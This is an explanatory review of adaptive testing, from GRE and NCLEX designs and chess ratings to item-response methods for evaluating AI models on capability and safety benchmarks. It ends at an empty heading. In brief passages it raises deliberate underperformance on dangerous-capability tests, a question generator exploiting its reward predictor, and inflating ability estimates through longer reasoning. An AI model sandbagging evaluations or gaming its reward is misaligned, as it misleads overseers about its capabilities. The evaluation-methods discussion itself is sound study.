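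The GRE's security problems returned in 2002. ETS found websites in Chinese and Korean with questions and answers that test takers had memorised from the live test. It suspended the computer test in mainland China, Hong Kong, Taiwan and South Korea from October and went back to paper, according to the press release in CERNET's *中国GRE考试转为笔试及考试暂停通知* (2002). This time ETS would use each paper version only once. CBS News' *Jig Is Up For GRE Cheaters* reported that officials had compared scores in 40 countries and found a significant rise only in these four places. The change affected more than 55,000 students a year.

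ETS first planned to replace the adaptive GRE with fixed forms given on a limited number of dates. The Harvard Crimson's *GRE Revisions Scrapped* reported that ETS dropped the plan in 2007, after spending four years and $12 million on it, because it couldn't provide enough seats. In August 2011 ETS introduced a multistage test, which adapts once per subject, between two sections of 20 questions. The Korea Times (2011) reported that the new version would be given entirely on computer in the four places where ETS had suspended the old one.

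Every examinee starts with a section of average difficulty. The result determines whether the second section is easy, medium or hard, and roughly a third of examinees get each. In an example from Wendler and Bridgeman, 20 correct answers out of 40 earn 146, 149 or 153 points on the 130-to-170 scale, depending on the difficulty of the second section. Examinees can skip questions and change answers within a section, which a test that adapts after every question normally can't allow. ETS can also check each set of sections before use and change the sets quickly.

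The test loses precision mainly in the first section, for examinees far from the average. Suppose an examinee is two units above average, all the first-section questions are Rasch items of average difficulty, and the second section matches the examinee perfectly. The 40 questions then provide 71% as much information as 40 matched questions would, so the standard error is 19% larger. An average examinee loses nothing. The real difference from question-by-question adaptation is smaller, because that method also needs some questions to find the right level.

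Some examinees are also routed to the wrong second section. In the ETS analysis, the standard error stayed near 3 points even for them, except at scores below 138. More complicated multistage designs did not improve reliability enough to justify the extra work.

### Randomised selection in 2026

Sharpnack, Tsigler and colleagues (2026), in *S2A3*, combine exposure control with a way to introduce new items without a separate trial. They work at Duolingo, whose English test universities use in admissions. Their rule computes each item's expected information r and then selects it with a probability proportional to

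w × r^β

where w is a Sympson-Hetter weight for the item and β sets how strongly the rule favours informative items. With equal weights and β at 0, every item is equally likely. With β at 1, an item with twice the information is twice as likely, and with β at 4 it is 16 times as likely. A very large β brings back maximum-information selection. The idea has a precursor from 1990, described by Georgiadou and colleagues, which raised the information to the fourth power.

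The difficulty and discrimination of a new item are uncertain, so the system uses Thompson sampling: before each selection, it draws one plausible pair of values for every item. Sometimes the draw gives a new item a high discrimination, which makes the rule more likely to select it and collect an answer. To protect scores, the system averages over all the plausible values when it updates the ability estimate. An item with a discrimination of 1 whose difficulty is uncertain by one unit is then treated roughly like an item with a discrimination of 0.85, and gives about 28% less information.

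The researchers simulated 100,000 sessions of two vocabulary tasks, with 18 and 9 questions. They aimed for a maximum exposure of 1% overall and 10% at any ability level. The overall maximum slightly exceeded its target, at 1.09% to 1.24%, while the maximum at any ability level stayed below 6%. When the scoring used both tasks together, the typical error on the first task was 0.468 with both Thompson sampling and fixed best estimates of each item's properties. On the second task, it was 0.432 with Thompson sampling and 0.430 with fixed estimates.

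Trying out uncertain items therefore hardly reduced precision in this simulation. But both versions used the same exposure control, so the study doesn't measure how much precision randomised selection loses compared with always taking the best item.

Su and colleagues did make that comparison, on questionnaires. On one with 50 items, their random rule used every item, and its error after ten questions matched that of maximum-information selection to two decimal places. The rule draws items almost evenly, since an item that would leave a 10% smaller standard error than another is only about 11% more likely to be selected. It would probably lose more accuracy on an exam pool with a few very sharp items and many weak ones. Using every item at least once in 100 sessions is also a much easier goal than a 1% cap.

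A programme that retires exposed items needs a steady supply of new ones. In *Learning Item Embeddings and Hyperparameters for IRT Calibration via Monte Carlo EM*, Sharpnack and Lo (2026) work on predicting an item's difficulty and discrimination from features such as word length and frequency, before anyone has answered it.

### Licensing against a pass mark

The NCLEX nursing exam became adaptive in 1994. It stops once it is clear whether the candidate has passed or failed. Since 2023, candidates have answered between 85 and 150 questions, 15 of which are unscored trial questions.

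If every scored question were a perfectly matched Rasch item, the standard error would be 0.24 on a minimum-length test and 0.17 on a maximum-length test. At one-sided 95% confidence, a candidate could stop at the minimum length if their estimate was at least 0.39 units from the pass mark. At the maximum length, the result would still be undecided for anyone whose estimate was within 0.28 units of the mark, and the exam then compares the final estimate with the mark. A candidate whose true ability was 0.17 units below the mark would pass about 16% of the time.

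Wendler and Bridgeman's collection describes pass-or-fail tests in general as using the questions that best target the pass mark, and rates them as the most efficient type of computer test. Aiming at one mark would give every candidate much the same questions, which would increase those questions' exposure. The nursing exam instead matches questions to each candidate's ability, which spreads use over more of the question pool with almost no loss of precision for borderline candidates.

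### Newcomers, separate pools and drift in chess

Chess organisations have to rate newcomers before they know much about them. FIDE requires five games against rated players before it publishes a first rating, and then uses a higher K-factor for new players. Lichess, a chess site that uses Glicko-2, starts players at 1500 and shows a question mark next to the rating until the rating deviation is small enough.

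A badly rated newcomer also affects other people's ratings. Suppose a newcomer rated 1500 plays at the level of 1900 and meets opponents who are correctly rated 1500. With K at 40, the newcomer gains about 16 points per game on average. The opponents, with K at 20, lose about 8 each, although they have not become worse. Glicko reduces this effect by giving less weight to results against opponents whose ratings are uncertain.

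Only differences between ratings affect the predictions, so adding 300 points to everyone in a pool would not change any prediction within it. FIDE keeps separate ratings for classical, rapid and blitz chess, and online sites have their own pools. An 1800 rating on one site may not represent the same skill as an 1800 rating on another. People who play in both pools can be used to compare the two scales, but they may not be typical of either pool.

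Improving players make ratings drift. If a child improves from 1200 to 1600 and everyone has the same K, the child's opponents lose a total of 400 points. FIDE gives most players under 18 a K of 40, so that opponents with a K of 20 lose only about half as many points as the young player gains.

That did not keep the scale stable. In March 2024 FIDE raised classical ratings below 2000 by 40% of their distance from 2000, so 1000 became 1400 and 1500 became 1700. A scale can rank players correctly but overstate how often the stronger player will win. The change kept the players in the same order but shrank a 100-point gap in that range to 60 points, which lowered the stronger player's expected score from 64% to 59%.

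### Losing on purpose

Some players deliberately lower their ratings to enter a weaker prize section or get easier opponents. With K at 20, each loss to an equally rated player lowers a player's rating by 10 points, so 20 such losses lower it by 200. Online, a strong player can get the same result faster by opening a new account.

The US Chess Federation limits this with rating floors. A player's floor is generally 200 points below their highest rating, rounded down to the nearest hundred, so someone who peaked at 1941 can't fall below 1700. But a player whose skill has really declined may then be overrated, and opponents who beat them gain points that the player doesn't lose.

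### Matchmaking for waiting time and enjoyment

An online game can only match players who are waiting at the same time. Suppose ratings follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 300, and one new player joins the queue every second. An average player looking for an opponent within 50 points would wait about 8 seconds. A player 900 points above average would wait about 11 minutes. Matchmaking systems therefore commonly allow larger rating gaps the longer someone waits, so the best players tend to get the least even matches.

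Companies also want their customers to come back. Activision considers connection quality and waiting time as well as skill when it matches *Call of Duty* players. In 2017, researchers at Electronic Arts, another game company, proposed pairing players so that they would be least likely to quit. Such a rule may give someone an easy opponent after several losses, even though the result would give the rating system very little information.

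The popularity of close matches in games is therefore weak evidence that close matches are best for measurement. Game records are also hard to reuse for other targets. The pairings depend on who was online, who joined with friends and how good the players' network connections were. Reweighting the records requires the probability of each pairing, which an analyst usually doesn't know.

### Which conditions AI evaluation shares

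AI models are much easier to test than people. An evaluator can run a model at any hour. In GRE research, questions seemed harder when they came later in the test, but an evaluator can avoid this effect by starting each question in a fresh session. The evaluator can also give some models the whole item bank to check whether the adaptive estimates are right, and repeat a question to measure how much a model's answers vary. However, limits on answer length could recreate the GRE's timing problem if a strong model gets harder questions and runs out of space.

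Arenas can pair models without waiting for a suitable opponent, because all the models are available at once. But they have to keep visitors interested, so they face the same conflict between enjoyment and measurement as game companies. Models don't improve as human players do, which removes one cause of drift, unless a developer changes a model without renaming it. Developers have little reason to lose on purpose in a public ranking, but more reason to do so in a test for dangerous capabilities, where a low score may make the model easier to release. Such a test often has a threshold, so the nursing exam's stopping rule suits it better than a rule designed for precise scores.

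Question security is harder with AI models than with human examinees, who remember only some of the questions they see. When a model runs on its developer's servers, the developer receives every question and can keep them all, and they may end up in the training data of later models. An outside evaluator who tests 22 versions from one developer, with 30 questions each from an evenly used pool of 300, would reveal about 90% of the pool. Evaluators therefore need to count exposure per developer instead of per model. They can avoid the problem by running the model on their own machines, or reduce it with an agreement that the developer will not keep the questions.

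## How many questions adaptive selection saves on stored benchmark answers

Public leaderboards hold the answers of thousands of models to the same questions, so researchers can try out a selection rule without running any model again. A replay study starts from a table with a row for each model and a column for each question, where each cell records whether the model passed. The researchers hold out some rows and calibrate the questions on the rest. They then run the adaptive test on each held-out model, revealing a stored answer only when the rule selects that question, and compare the final estimate with the one from the model's whole row.

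In *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2025) ran one of the largest replays, using a method called ATLAS on stored answers from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of freely available models. They calibrated it on 3,467 to 4,680 models, depending on the benchmark, and tested it on 386 to 521 others. ATLAS starts with a question of average difficulty, then picks each next question at random from the five most informative. It asks at least 30 questions and stops when the standard error falls to 0.1 or after 500 questions.

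The conference abstract of *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* reports that ATLAS needed 41 of the 5,600 questions in HellaSwag, a benchmark of everyday situations that a model has to complete sensibly. ATLAS's ability estimates differed from those based on the full benchmark by 0.157 on average. An error of that size changes the predicted pass rate by about four percentage points on a Rasch item that a model has an even chance of passing.

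Li and colleagues summarise the saving as up to 90%, but it was 99% on HellaSwag and 89% on ARC, a set of 839 school science questions. These percentages depend heavily on the benchmark's length, because a random sample of 100 questions estimates accuracy with a standard error of at most five percentage points whether the benchmark has 1,000 questions or 50,000. A more useful measure is how many questions another short test would need for the same precision.

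### Compared with random questions

In their medical study, Zheng and colleagues simulated 3,600 examinees on their bank of 2,815 questions. To reach a reliability of 0.90, the adaptive test needed 58 questions on average and random selection needed 89. These are savings of 97.9% and 96.8% compared with the full bank, so nearly all of the adaptive test's saving came from stopping once the estimate was precise enough.

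Adaptive selection could gain little in this bank because most questions were nearly interchangeable. The difficulties had a standard deviation of only 0.20, and the discriminations averaged 1.01 with a standard deviation of 0.08. The hardest question had a difficulty of 1.44, well below the ability of the best model, OpenAI's o1, at 2.25. Because every question was too easy for o1, the test needed 73 questions to measure it, compared with only 23 for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

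Zheng and colleagues then ran 38 real models twice, once on the full bank and once adaptively. The two sets of ability estimates had a correlation of 0.988, and the rankings were identical. This agreement is closer than the method should produce, since standard errors of about 0.3 imply a correlation of about 0.93. Fourteen neighbouring pairs in the ranking differ by 0.02 or less on the full bank, so the adaptive run should have had a nearly even chance of reversing each pair. Zheng and colleagues attribute the match to clear gaps between groups of models, but those gaps can't explain the matching order within a group. In other evaluations, some models will probably change places.

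In the first version of the ATLAS paper, Li and colleagues reported an average error of 0.154 on HellaSwag with 39 adaptive questions and 0.231 with 100 random ones. If the error from random selection shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, it would take about 225 random questions to match ATLAS, nearly six times as many. The gain was much smaller on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. In the later version of the paper, 70 adaptive questions gave the same error on GSM8K as 100 random ones.

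### Compared with a well-chosen fixed subset

An evaluator can also choose a small set of informative questions once and give it to every model. This fixed subset requires data from earlier models, as an adaptive test does, but it needs no software to select questions during the test. Its disadvantage is that some questions will be too easy or too hard for any particular model.

Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, compared the two approaches for tracking a model during training. They calibrated six benchmarks on 102 models, excluding close relatives of their test models. They then replayed 61 to 94 checkpoints (saved intermediate versions) from each of six training runs. On MMLU, a broad exam, their adaptive method, Fluid Benchmarking, beat random sampling on two measures with one fiftieth of the questions.

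The researchers measured validity by using a model's result on one benchmark to predict its rank on another benchmark of the same skill, then counting how many places off the prediction was. They also measured total variation, which is the sum of the sizes of the score's changes between successive checkpoints, divided by the net change over the whole run. A score that climbs steadily has a total variation of about 1.

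The next table compares Fluid Benchmarking with three published methods of choosing a fixed subset, all using the same number of questions. Lower values are better.

| Fixed subset | Questions per benchmark | Rank error, fixed | Rank error, adaptive | Total variation, fixed | Total variation, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor Points | 10 | 20.0 | 10.1 | 28.3 | 10.7 |
| Anchor Points | 50 | 15.2 | 8.8 | 19.1 | 6.5 |
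| tinyBenchmarks | 100 | 9.8 | 8.7 | 30.5 | 6.1 |
| metabench | 143 | 8.7 | 8.6 | 17.9 | 5.5 |

Compared with the best fixed subset, adaptive selection hardly improved validity, but it reduced total variation by more than two thirds. Hofmann and colleagues attribute the gain in validity to scoring answers with an item response model, which an evaluator can also do with a fixed subset. They attribute the smoother training curves to adaptive selection. Smoother curves help a laboratory see whether the latest stretch of training worked, although a total variation of 5.5 still means the curves move up and down a lot.

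Adaptive testing ranked finished models only slightly better than a fixed subset of questions did. Balkır and colleagues ranked sets of four held-out models on nine combinations of dataset and metric, using the equivalent of 20 questions per model. They measured agreement with the full ranking by Kendall's tau, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. Adaptive testing scored 0.75, a fixed subset of informative questions 0.71 and random questions 0.62, which correspond to about 88%, 86% and 81% of pairs in the right order. The adaptive test and the fixed subset each did best on four of the nine combinations.

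The difference was larger when the test models came from unfamiliar developers. Balkır and colleagues calibrated on models from OpenAI, Meta and Google, then ranked one model each from Mistral, Qwen and Amazon. Adaptive testing scored 0.76, the fixed subset 0.63 and random questions 0.58. The fixed subset ranked the three models perfectly on five combinations, but put them in roughly reverse order on both metrics for TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. With only three models, one reversed pair lowers tau from 1 to 0.33, so this is weak evidence that adaptive testing is better in general.

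The adaptive procedure was right on 99% of the pairs it put in order. But it called 51% of all pairs ties, while only 26% were ties on the full data, so much of its accuracy came from leaving difficult pairs undecided.

### Six safety benchmarks

Safety benchmarks look well suited to short tests, because most models refuse most harmful requests and many questions don't distinguish between models. In *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) applied Fluid Benchmarking to six safety benchmarks, with stored answers from 29 to 82 models each. They repeatedly held out ten models and used the others to calibrate the questions and choose fixed subsets.

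One of their methods, marginal Fisher information, builds a subset by repeatedly adding the question that most reduces the sum of the standard errors of the calibration models' ability estimates. A question that is informative about the same models as one already chosen therefore adds less than one that covers a different range of ability.

The table gives the rank correlation with the full benchmark. Except for SafetyBench, the number of questions is the smallest tried at which adaptive selection reached a correlation of 0.90. The fifth column uses the best of five fixed-subset methods for each benchmark, which favours fixed subsets because an evaluator wouldn't know in advance which method would do best.

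| Benchmark | Questions used | Adaptive | Marginal Fisher subset | Best fixed subset | Best random method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 6 of 5,694 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.74 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 51 of 1,000 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.79 |
| HarmBench | 17 of 400 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| SafetyBench | over 3,000 of 11,435 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| SimpleSafety | 20 of 100 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.75 |
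| WMDP (Bio) | 78 of 1,273 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.86 |

Adaptive selection saved the most on AIR-Bench, where it needed six questions, a saving of 99.9%. But 38 random questions reached 0.93 there and still saved 99.3%. Random selection did slightly better than adaptive selection on HarmBench and much better on SafetyBench, where it reached 0.90 with about 556 questions.

The failure on SafetyBench was probably due to having too few calibration models. With ten of the 29 models held out, only 19 were left to estimate the discrimination of more than 11,000 questions. Some ordinary questions will appear highly discriminating by chance, and a rule that selects for the highest information will pick them. Random selection doesn't use the estimates, so it avoids this problem.

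A rank correlation of 0.90 also allows many mistakes. If a test of ten models swapped first place with second, third with fourth and so on, the correlation would still be 0.94. An evaluator who wants to find the safest model therefore needs a stricter criterion. Selection can also miss rare failures. Before building the fixed subsets, Spagliardi and colleagues removed questions on which the models hardly differed, but a new model might fail one that every earlier model handled safely.

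### Adding the cost of calibration

The savings so far leave out the work of calibrating the questions. Balkır and colleagues calibrated on 17 models, each at four settings of the randomness in its answers, which took as much work as 68 full evaluations. Each later adaptive test saved about 98% of a full evaluation, so it took about 70 tests to make up for the calibration. The total saving would be about half after 140 tests and 88% after 680.

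Some evaluators can use existing calibration data instead of collecting their own. Li and colleagues used answers already collected for a public leaderboard, as did Hofmann and colleagues. Zheng and colleagues used question difficulties from a national exam taken by more than 40,000 Chinese medical students. Using the exam also kept the questions out of public view, but it assumes that the questions students find hard are informative about AI models too.

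In *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) propose predicting the difficulty of a new benchmark's questions from their text. They convert each question into a list of numbers that represents its content, and train a predictor to produce the difficulties that best fit the stored answers. Adding a question then requires one prediction instead of runs on many models. They report that this works about as well as ordinary calibration.

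Truong and colleagues drew on 172 AI models and 22 datasets. Their Rasch model, which gave each AI model a single ability across all the datasets, predicted hidden answers fairly well. Given one hidden pass and one hidden failure, it gave the pass the higher chance of being correct 83% of the time on average. Estimating a separate ability for each dataset raised this to 87%. Adding a discrimination parameter for each question didn't help, probably because there were too few AI models to estimate it. They report that measuring ability this way roughly halved the number of questions needed on average and cut it by up to 86%.

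They also trained a language model to write new questions of a requested difficulty, for when the bank has none at the level the adaptive test needs. The generator first learns from existing questions. It then gets a higher reward the closer its question's predicted difficulty is to the target. Because the reward depends on the difficulty predictor, the generator can learn to exploit the predictor's mistakes. An evaluator still has to check that each question has a correct answer and that models find it as hard as predicted.

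In a summary under the same title, Truong and colleagues describe a replay with one held-out model, Llama 3.1 8B, on a dataset of online comments. Over the first 200 questions, adaptive selection estimated the model's ability with much less error than random selection. They have added adaptive testing to HELM, Stanford's evaluation software, and published question difficulties for 22 datasets, so anyone who evaluates a model on those datasets can skip the calibration.

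Calibration also takes less work if each model provides more information. *Latency-Response Theory Model* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) records how much reasoning a model writes before answering, as well as whether it answers correctly. Among more than 80 open models tested on four sets of competition mathematics problems, the more able ones tended to write longer reasoning. Using this pattern made ability estimates more precise and reduced the number of models needed for calibration. But if length counts as evidence of ability, a developer could raise a model's estimate by making it write more.

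### Ability and accuracy are different targets

Most benchmark users want to know what share of all the questions a model would pass. Its pass rate on an adaptive test doesn't show this, because the test is designed to pick questions that the model has about an even chance of passing. In the medical study, Qwen2.5-72B passed 73% of the full bank but only 56% of its 32 adaptive questions, while Qwen2.5-3B passed 46% of the bank and 62.5% of its 24 adaptive questions. Ranking the two by adaptive pass rate would put the weaker model first.

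An evaluator can convert the ability estimate back into an expected accuracy. If the test has asked n of the benchmark's N questions, the estimate is

(n/N) × (share of the asked questions passed) + (1 − n/N) × (average predicted chance of passing the others)

When ATLAS uses 70 of the 1,306 questions in GSM8K, about 95% of its estimate comes from predictions. Those predictions are correct only if a single ability explains how the model would do on the remaining questions.

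Li and colleagues report errors in both ability and reconstructed accuracy. The table gives the average error, with accuracy in percentage points.

| Method | GSM8K questions | Ability error | Accuracy error | ARC questions | Ability error | Accuracy error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 100 | 0.150 | 2.6 | 100 | 0.183 | 2.9 |
| tinyBenchmarks | 100 | 0.164 | 2.8 | 99 | 0.172 | 3.1 |
| metabench, first subset | 237 | 0.103 | 2.2 | 145 | 0.134 | 2.7 |
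| metabench, second subset | 249 | 0.096 | 2.0 | 100 | 0.134 | 3.3 |
| ATLAS | 70 | 0.150 | 3.9 | 89 | 0.084 | 3.2 |

On ARC, ATLAS had less than half the ability error of random selection but a slightly higher accuracy error. On GSM8K, its accuracy error with 70 questions was 50% higher than with 100 random questions. By the square-root rule, about 45 random questions would have matched it, so adaptive selection saved no questions for estimating accuracy on this benchmark.

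The ability comparison favours ATLAS because the reference abilities come from the same measurement model. A two-parameter model weights each answer in proportion to the question's discrimination, while accuracy weights every question equally. An ability estimated from the full benchmark therefore already depends most on the highly discriminating questions that an adaptive test picks.

Differences in ability can also look more important than they are. On the Anthropic Red Team benchmark, 67 of 77 models gave safe answers to more than 95% of the prompts, but Spagliardi and colleagues found that these models' abilities ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. The logistic scale stretches small differences near 100%. Going from two failures in 1,000 to one raises the log-odds of a safe answer by 0.7, although only one answer has changed. Li and colleagues found that 23% to 31% of more than 3,000 models moved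 by over ten places when ranked by ability instead of accuracy, but ten places is a very small move in a list that long.

Ability is a better target than raw score when different models have answered different questions. Truong and colleagues give the example of hospitals that can't share their patients' data. Each hospital can test a model only on its own questions, so a raw score would depend on how hard those questions were.

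The item response model can also help find faulty questions. In the first version of their paper, Li and colleagues found that 3% to 6% of the questions had negative discrimination, meaning that stronger models were less likely to pass them. They attribute this to errors in the answer keys or the questions. Selecting questions by Fisher information won't avoid them, because Fisher information depends on the square of the discrimination, so the sign has no effect. The evaluator has to remove them before testing.

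### Choosing questions adaptively while measuring accuracy

Wu, Nair and Candès (2026), in *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees*, keep accuracy on the full benchmark as the target. Their method, called Factorized Active Querying, first uses past results to predict the new model's chance of passing each question. It describes every model and every question by several numbers, so two models with the same overall score can have different strengths. Then it draws questions at random with unequal probabilities and uses the answers to correct the prediction. Each answer gives one estimate of the benchmark accuracy:

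average predicted chance over all N questions + (1/N) × (x − p)/q

Here x is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, p is the predicted chance of passing the question drawn, and q is the probability with which the method drew it. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions and the average prediction is 0.70. The method draws a question with probability 0.002, twice the probability under uniform sampling, and predicts a 60% chance of passing. A pass gives an estimate of 0.70 + 0.4/2 = 0.90, and a failure gives 0.70 − 0.6/2 = 0.40. The final result is the average of the estimates from all the questions drawn.

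As in PP-Rank, dividing by q corrects for the unequal selection, and any bias in the predictions cancels on average. Better predictions narrow the error margin.

The draws favour questions with uncertain answers, but less strongly than an ordinary adaptive test does. When each question's pass probability p is known, the best rule draws questions in proportion to √(p(1 − p)). A question with a 50% chance of a pass is only 1.7 times as likely to be drawn as one with a 90% chance, and five times as likely as one with a 99% chance. Early in the test, the method also favours questions that reveal most about the new model's strengths. By default, it reserves 5% of the probability for uniform sampling, so that every question can be drawn.

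Wu and colleagues sorted about 4,400 models with stored answers by release date, then used the earlier half for past results and the later half as test models. In a replay on the 12,000 questions of MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, 1,500 adaptively drawn questions gave an error margin as narrow as about 7,500 uniformly sampled ones. Across MMLU-Pro and a second suite of 9,500 questions, the method matched the precision of four to five times as many uniformly sampled questions. That multiple was 1.8 to 2.4 times the strongest alternative's. Wu and colleagues picked that alternative after seeing the test results, which favours the alternative in the comparison.

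The 95% intervals contained the true benchmark accuracy close to 95% of the time, and at the smallest budgets coverage fell short by less than one percentage point. This held for older and newer test models, and for weak and strong ones. The coverage guarantee is for large samples and applies only to accuracy on the stored benchmark.

A four- to fivefold saving is much smaller than 99.9%, but the task is stricter. The method used at least 300 questions on MMLU-Pro, about seven times as many as ATLAS used on HellaSwag. The saving also depends on past results, and most of it disappeared when only 0.1% of them were available. For GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the researchers used no past results and instead borrowed information from similar questions in MMLU-Pro. The method then did no better than uniform sampling with 1.32 times as many questions.

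### What stored answers leave out

Test models in a replay often resemble the calibration models. Public leaderboards contain many slightly modified versions of the same base model, and when some versions are used for calibration and others for testing, the estimated question difficulties fit the test models unusually well. Hofmann and colleagues removed such variants, Balkır and colleagues held out whole model families, and Wu and colleagues split the models by date. These are better tests of how a method would do on a new model, although all the models already existed when the researchers designed their methods. Calibration may also go out of date as models improve.

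Stored answers are also fixed. A live model may answer the same question differently on a second run, even at settings meant to prevent this, and a replay with only one stored answer per question can't show how much this would change the estimate.

A replay also can't show what happens when developers train on the questions that an adaptive test selects most often. Li and colleagues argue that ATLAS resists this because the average question appeared in roughly 10% of tests or fewer. But that average reveals little about how often the most popular questions appeared. In the first version's results for HellaSwag, the tests given to two models shared about 16% of their questions on average. If ATLAS had used every question in the bank equally often, tests of the same length would have shared less than 1%.

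## Adaptive capability tests on new and stronger models

An adaptive test relies on question difficulties estimated from earlier models. If different questions are hard for a new model, the test selects the wrong questions and misestimates the model's ability from its answers. The best evidence on changing systems comes from a company that kept testing an AI agent while its developers were altering it.

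### A working agent that kept changing

She and Lin (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking in Production*, studied an agent that answers questions about data. The agent uses a language model and tools for finding and analysing information, and has tens of thousands of monthly users. Its developers repeatedly test new versions on a 519-question benchmark, and each run takes about three hours. She and Lin collected 574 runs over 52 days, calibrated their methods on the first 287 and tested them on the 287 that followed.

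They compared four ways of running only part of the benchmark:

- Random sampling draws questions at random and reports the pass rate.
- Caching skips questions that the agent has nearly always passed, or nearly always failed, over the past week, and reuses the usual result.
- The main fixed subset sorts the questions by Rasch difficulty, divides them into equal groups and takes the middle question from each group.
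- Adaptive testing comes in two versions. One uses the Rasch model. The other gives the agent several abilities, gives each question a separate discrimination for each ability, and selects by D-optimality.

The adaptive versions fill in the results for unasked questions with predicted chances of passing. The table gives the average error in the estimated pass rate, in percentage points.

| Questions asked | Random | Fixed subset | Adaptive, Rasch | Adaptive, several abilities |
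|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.48 | 7.57 | 10.94 | 5.07 |
| 50 | 4.41 | 3.28 | 6.46 | 2.81 |
| 100 | 2.94 | 2.65 | 2.92 | 1.97 |
| 200 | 1.79 | 1.40 | 1.37 | 1.03 |
| 300 | 1.18 | 0.99 | 0.79 | 0.58 |

The Rasch version was worse than random sampling at every budget up to 75 questions, about equal at 100 and better from 150. With 50 questions asked, predictions make up about 90% of the estimate, so the estimate is only as good as the model that produces them. The Rasch rule picks questions near the agent's overall level, whatever skill they test. If most of them need the same skill, the test uses the agent's result on that skill to predict its score on the whole benchmark. She and Lin attribute the other version's better results to its modelling of several abilities, which let it choose questions about skills it hadn't yet covered.

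Later in the run, actual answers replace most of the predictions. The remaining questions are mostly very easy or very hard, so their results are easy to predict. This is probably why even the Rasch version overtook random sampling.

With several abilities, 200 questions gave the same precision as about 330 random ones, a saving of 40%.

Caching was less accurate than random sampling. Its error was 1.54 points with 69% of the questions run, compared with 0.93 for a random 67%. A cached failure stays on record even if the latest change to the agent fixed it. However, caching ranked the runs well. With 20% of the questions run, its scores were off by 7.4 points on average but had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the full results. Runs on the same day share cached results, so many of their scores are probably wrong in the same direction.

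She and Lin also built fixed subsets by grouping similar questions. Subsets of 200 or more questions did worse than random sampling. They suggest that runs of a single agent contain too few distinct patterns to estimate several discriminations per question reliably. But the best adaptive test used the same kind of estimates, so this can't be the whole explanation.

Despite these results, the company deployed the fixed subset based on difficulty. Its evaluation system runs questions in parallel, and an adaptive test has to wait for each answer before choosing the next question. If each question took two minutes, 200 in sequence would take 6 hours and 40 minutes, more than twice as long as the full benchmark takes now. Choosing questions in batches would reduce the delay. A fixed subset also lets developers see which questions a new version has started to fail.

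The old difficulty estimates still worked fairly well on other agents. The researchers applied the fixed subsets, without recalibration, to 299 runs from five other agent families. At 200 questions, the average error was 1.47 points, against 1.86 for random sampling. But in one family of 51 runs, the subset's rank correlation with the full results was only 0.51, against 0.62 for random sampling. Calibrating on a single day's 14 runs worked about as well as using all four weeks, possibly, She and Lin suggest, because the agent changed little from day to day. They recommend recalibrating after any major change and periodically running the full benchmark as a check.

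The study therefore supports reusing difficulties for an agent that changes gradually. It did not test adaptive selection on other agents, and 52 days is too short to show what happens when a much stronger generation of models arrives.

### When every question is too easy

If a model passes 98% of the hardest questions in a bank, each of those questions provides 0.98 × 0.02 = 0.02 units of information, about a thirteenth of what a matched Rasch item provides. Reaching a standard error of 0.316 would take about 510 such questions instead of 40 matched ones. The model has a 55% chance of passing every question in a test of 30. If it does, the answers set no upper limit on its ability, and a Bayesian estimate depends heavily on the starting assumption.

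Comparing two models at this level also takes many questions. If one model passes 98% of the questions and the other 99%, each needs more than 1,100 separate questions before the 95% margin of error is as small as the difference between them. Adaptive selection can't help much, because the bank has no harder questions to select.

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Benchmarks?*, looked for this ceiling in 11 benchmarks with 41,871 questions, using answers from 12 models. The hardest questions rarely had a difficulty above 1.0, while the best models had abilities well above 3.0. Under the Rasch model, a model whose ability is two units above a question's difficulty has an 88% chance of answering it correctly. The models tested included DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 1.5, which are much weaker than the best models of late 2026, so the gap on these benchmarks has probably grown.

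The size of the gap is uncertain, though, because Zhou and colleagues used a four-parameter formula that gives each question its own maximum pass rate. If strong models fail a question half the time, the formula can fit that result by rating the question very difficult, or by rating it easier with a maximum pass rate of 50%. Results from twelve models provide little evidence for which is right.

When models score near the ceiling, mistakes in the benchmark also matter more, because they cause a larger share of the remaining failures. Truong, Goodman and colleagues (2026) report in *A Measurement Science Roadmap* that about 8.8% of the GSM8K mathematics questions have errors such as wrong answer keys. For one question, the marking accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00". In their example, removing the flawed questions raised DeepSeek-R1 from ninth to second among 11 models, and its score from 80.9%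 to 94.6%. Removing 8.8% of the questions could raise the score to at most 88.7%, so something else, such as re-marking answers, must also have changed it.

To raise the ceiling, an evaluator needs harder questions and a way to place them on the scale. If every available model fails a new question, the evaluator can tell that it is hard but not how hard. The evaluator can instead predict a question's difficulty from its text. According to the roadmap by Truong and colleagues, such predictions had a correlation of 0.77 with measured difficulty for school reading tests, but researchers have not yet tested them on tasks such as multi-step reasoning.

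### When questions enter the training data

A question that a model has seen in training is easier for that model than its recorded difficulty implies. A model with an ability of 0 should pass 27% of Rasch items of difficulty 1. If it has memorised a fifth of the items and passes all of those, its pass rate rises to 42%, which corresponds to an ability of 0.66. If it has memorised half, its pass rate is 63% and its apparent ability is 1.55.

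An adaptive test is especially vulnerable to memorised answers if it keeps using the same questions. Exposure control addresses this problem. The test may also choose harder questions after a model gives memorised answers, which corrects the ability estimate if those questions are new to the model, but not if they have leaked too.

Leakage can be impossible to detect from the leaked questions alone. If training makes every question half a unit easier for a new model, its answers look the same as those of a model whose ability is half a unit higher. The evaluator also needs new, private questions, calibrated by running older models whose abilities are known, so those models must remain available. If the new model scores 2.0 on the public questions and 1.2 on the private ones, memorisation is a likely explanation for the gap.

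### Several abilities behind one score

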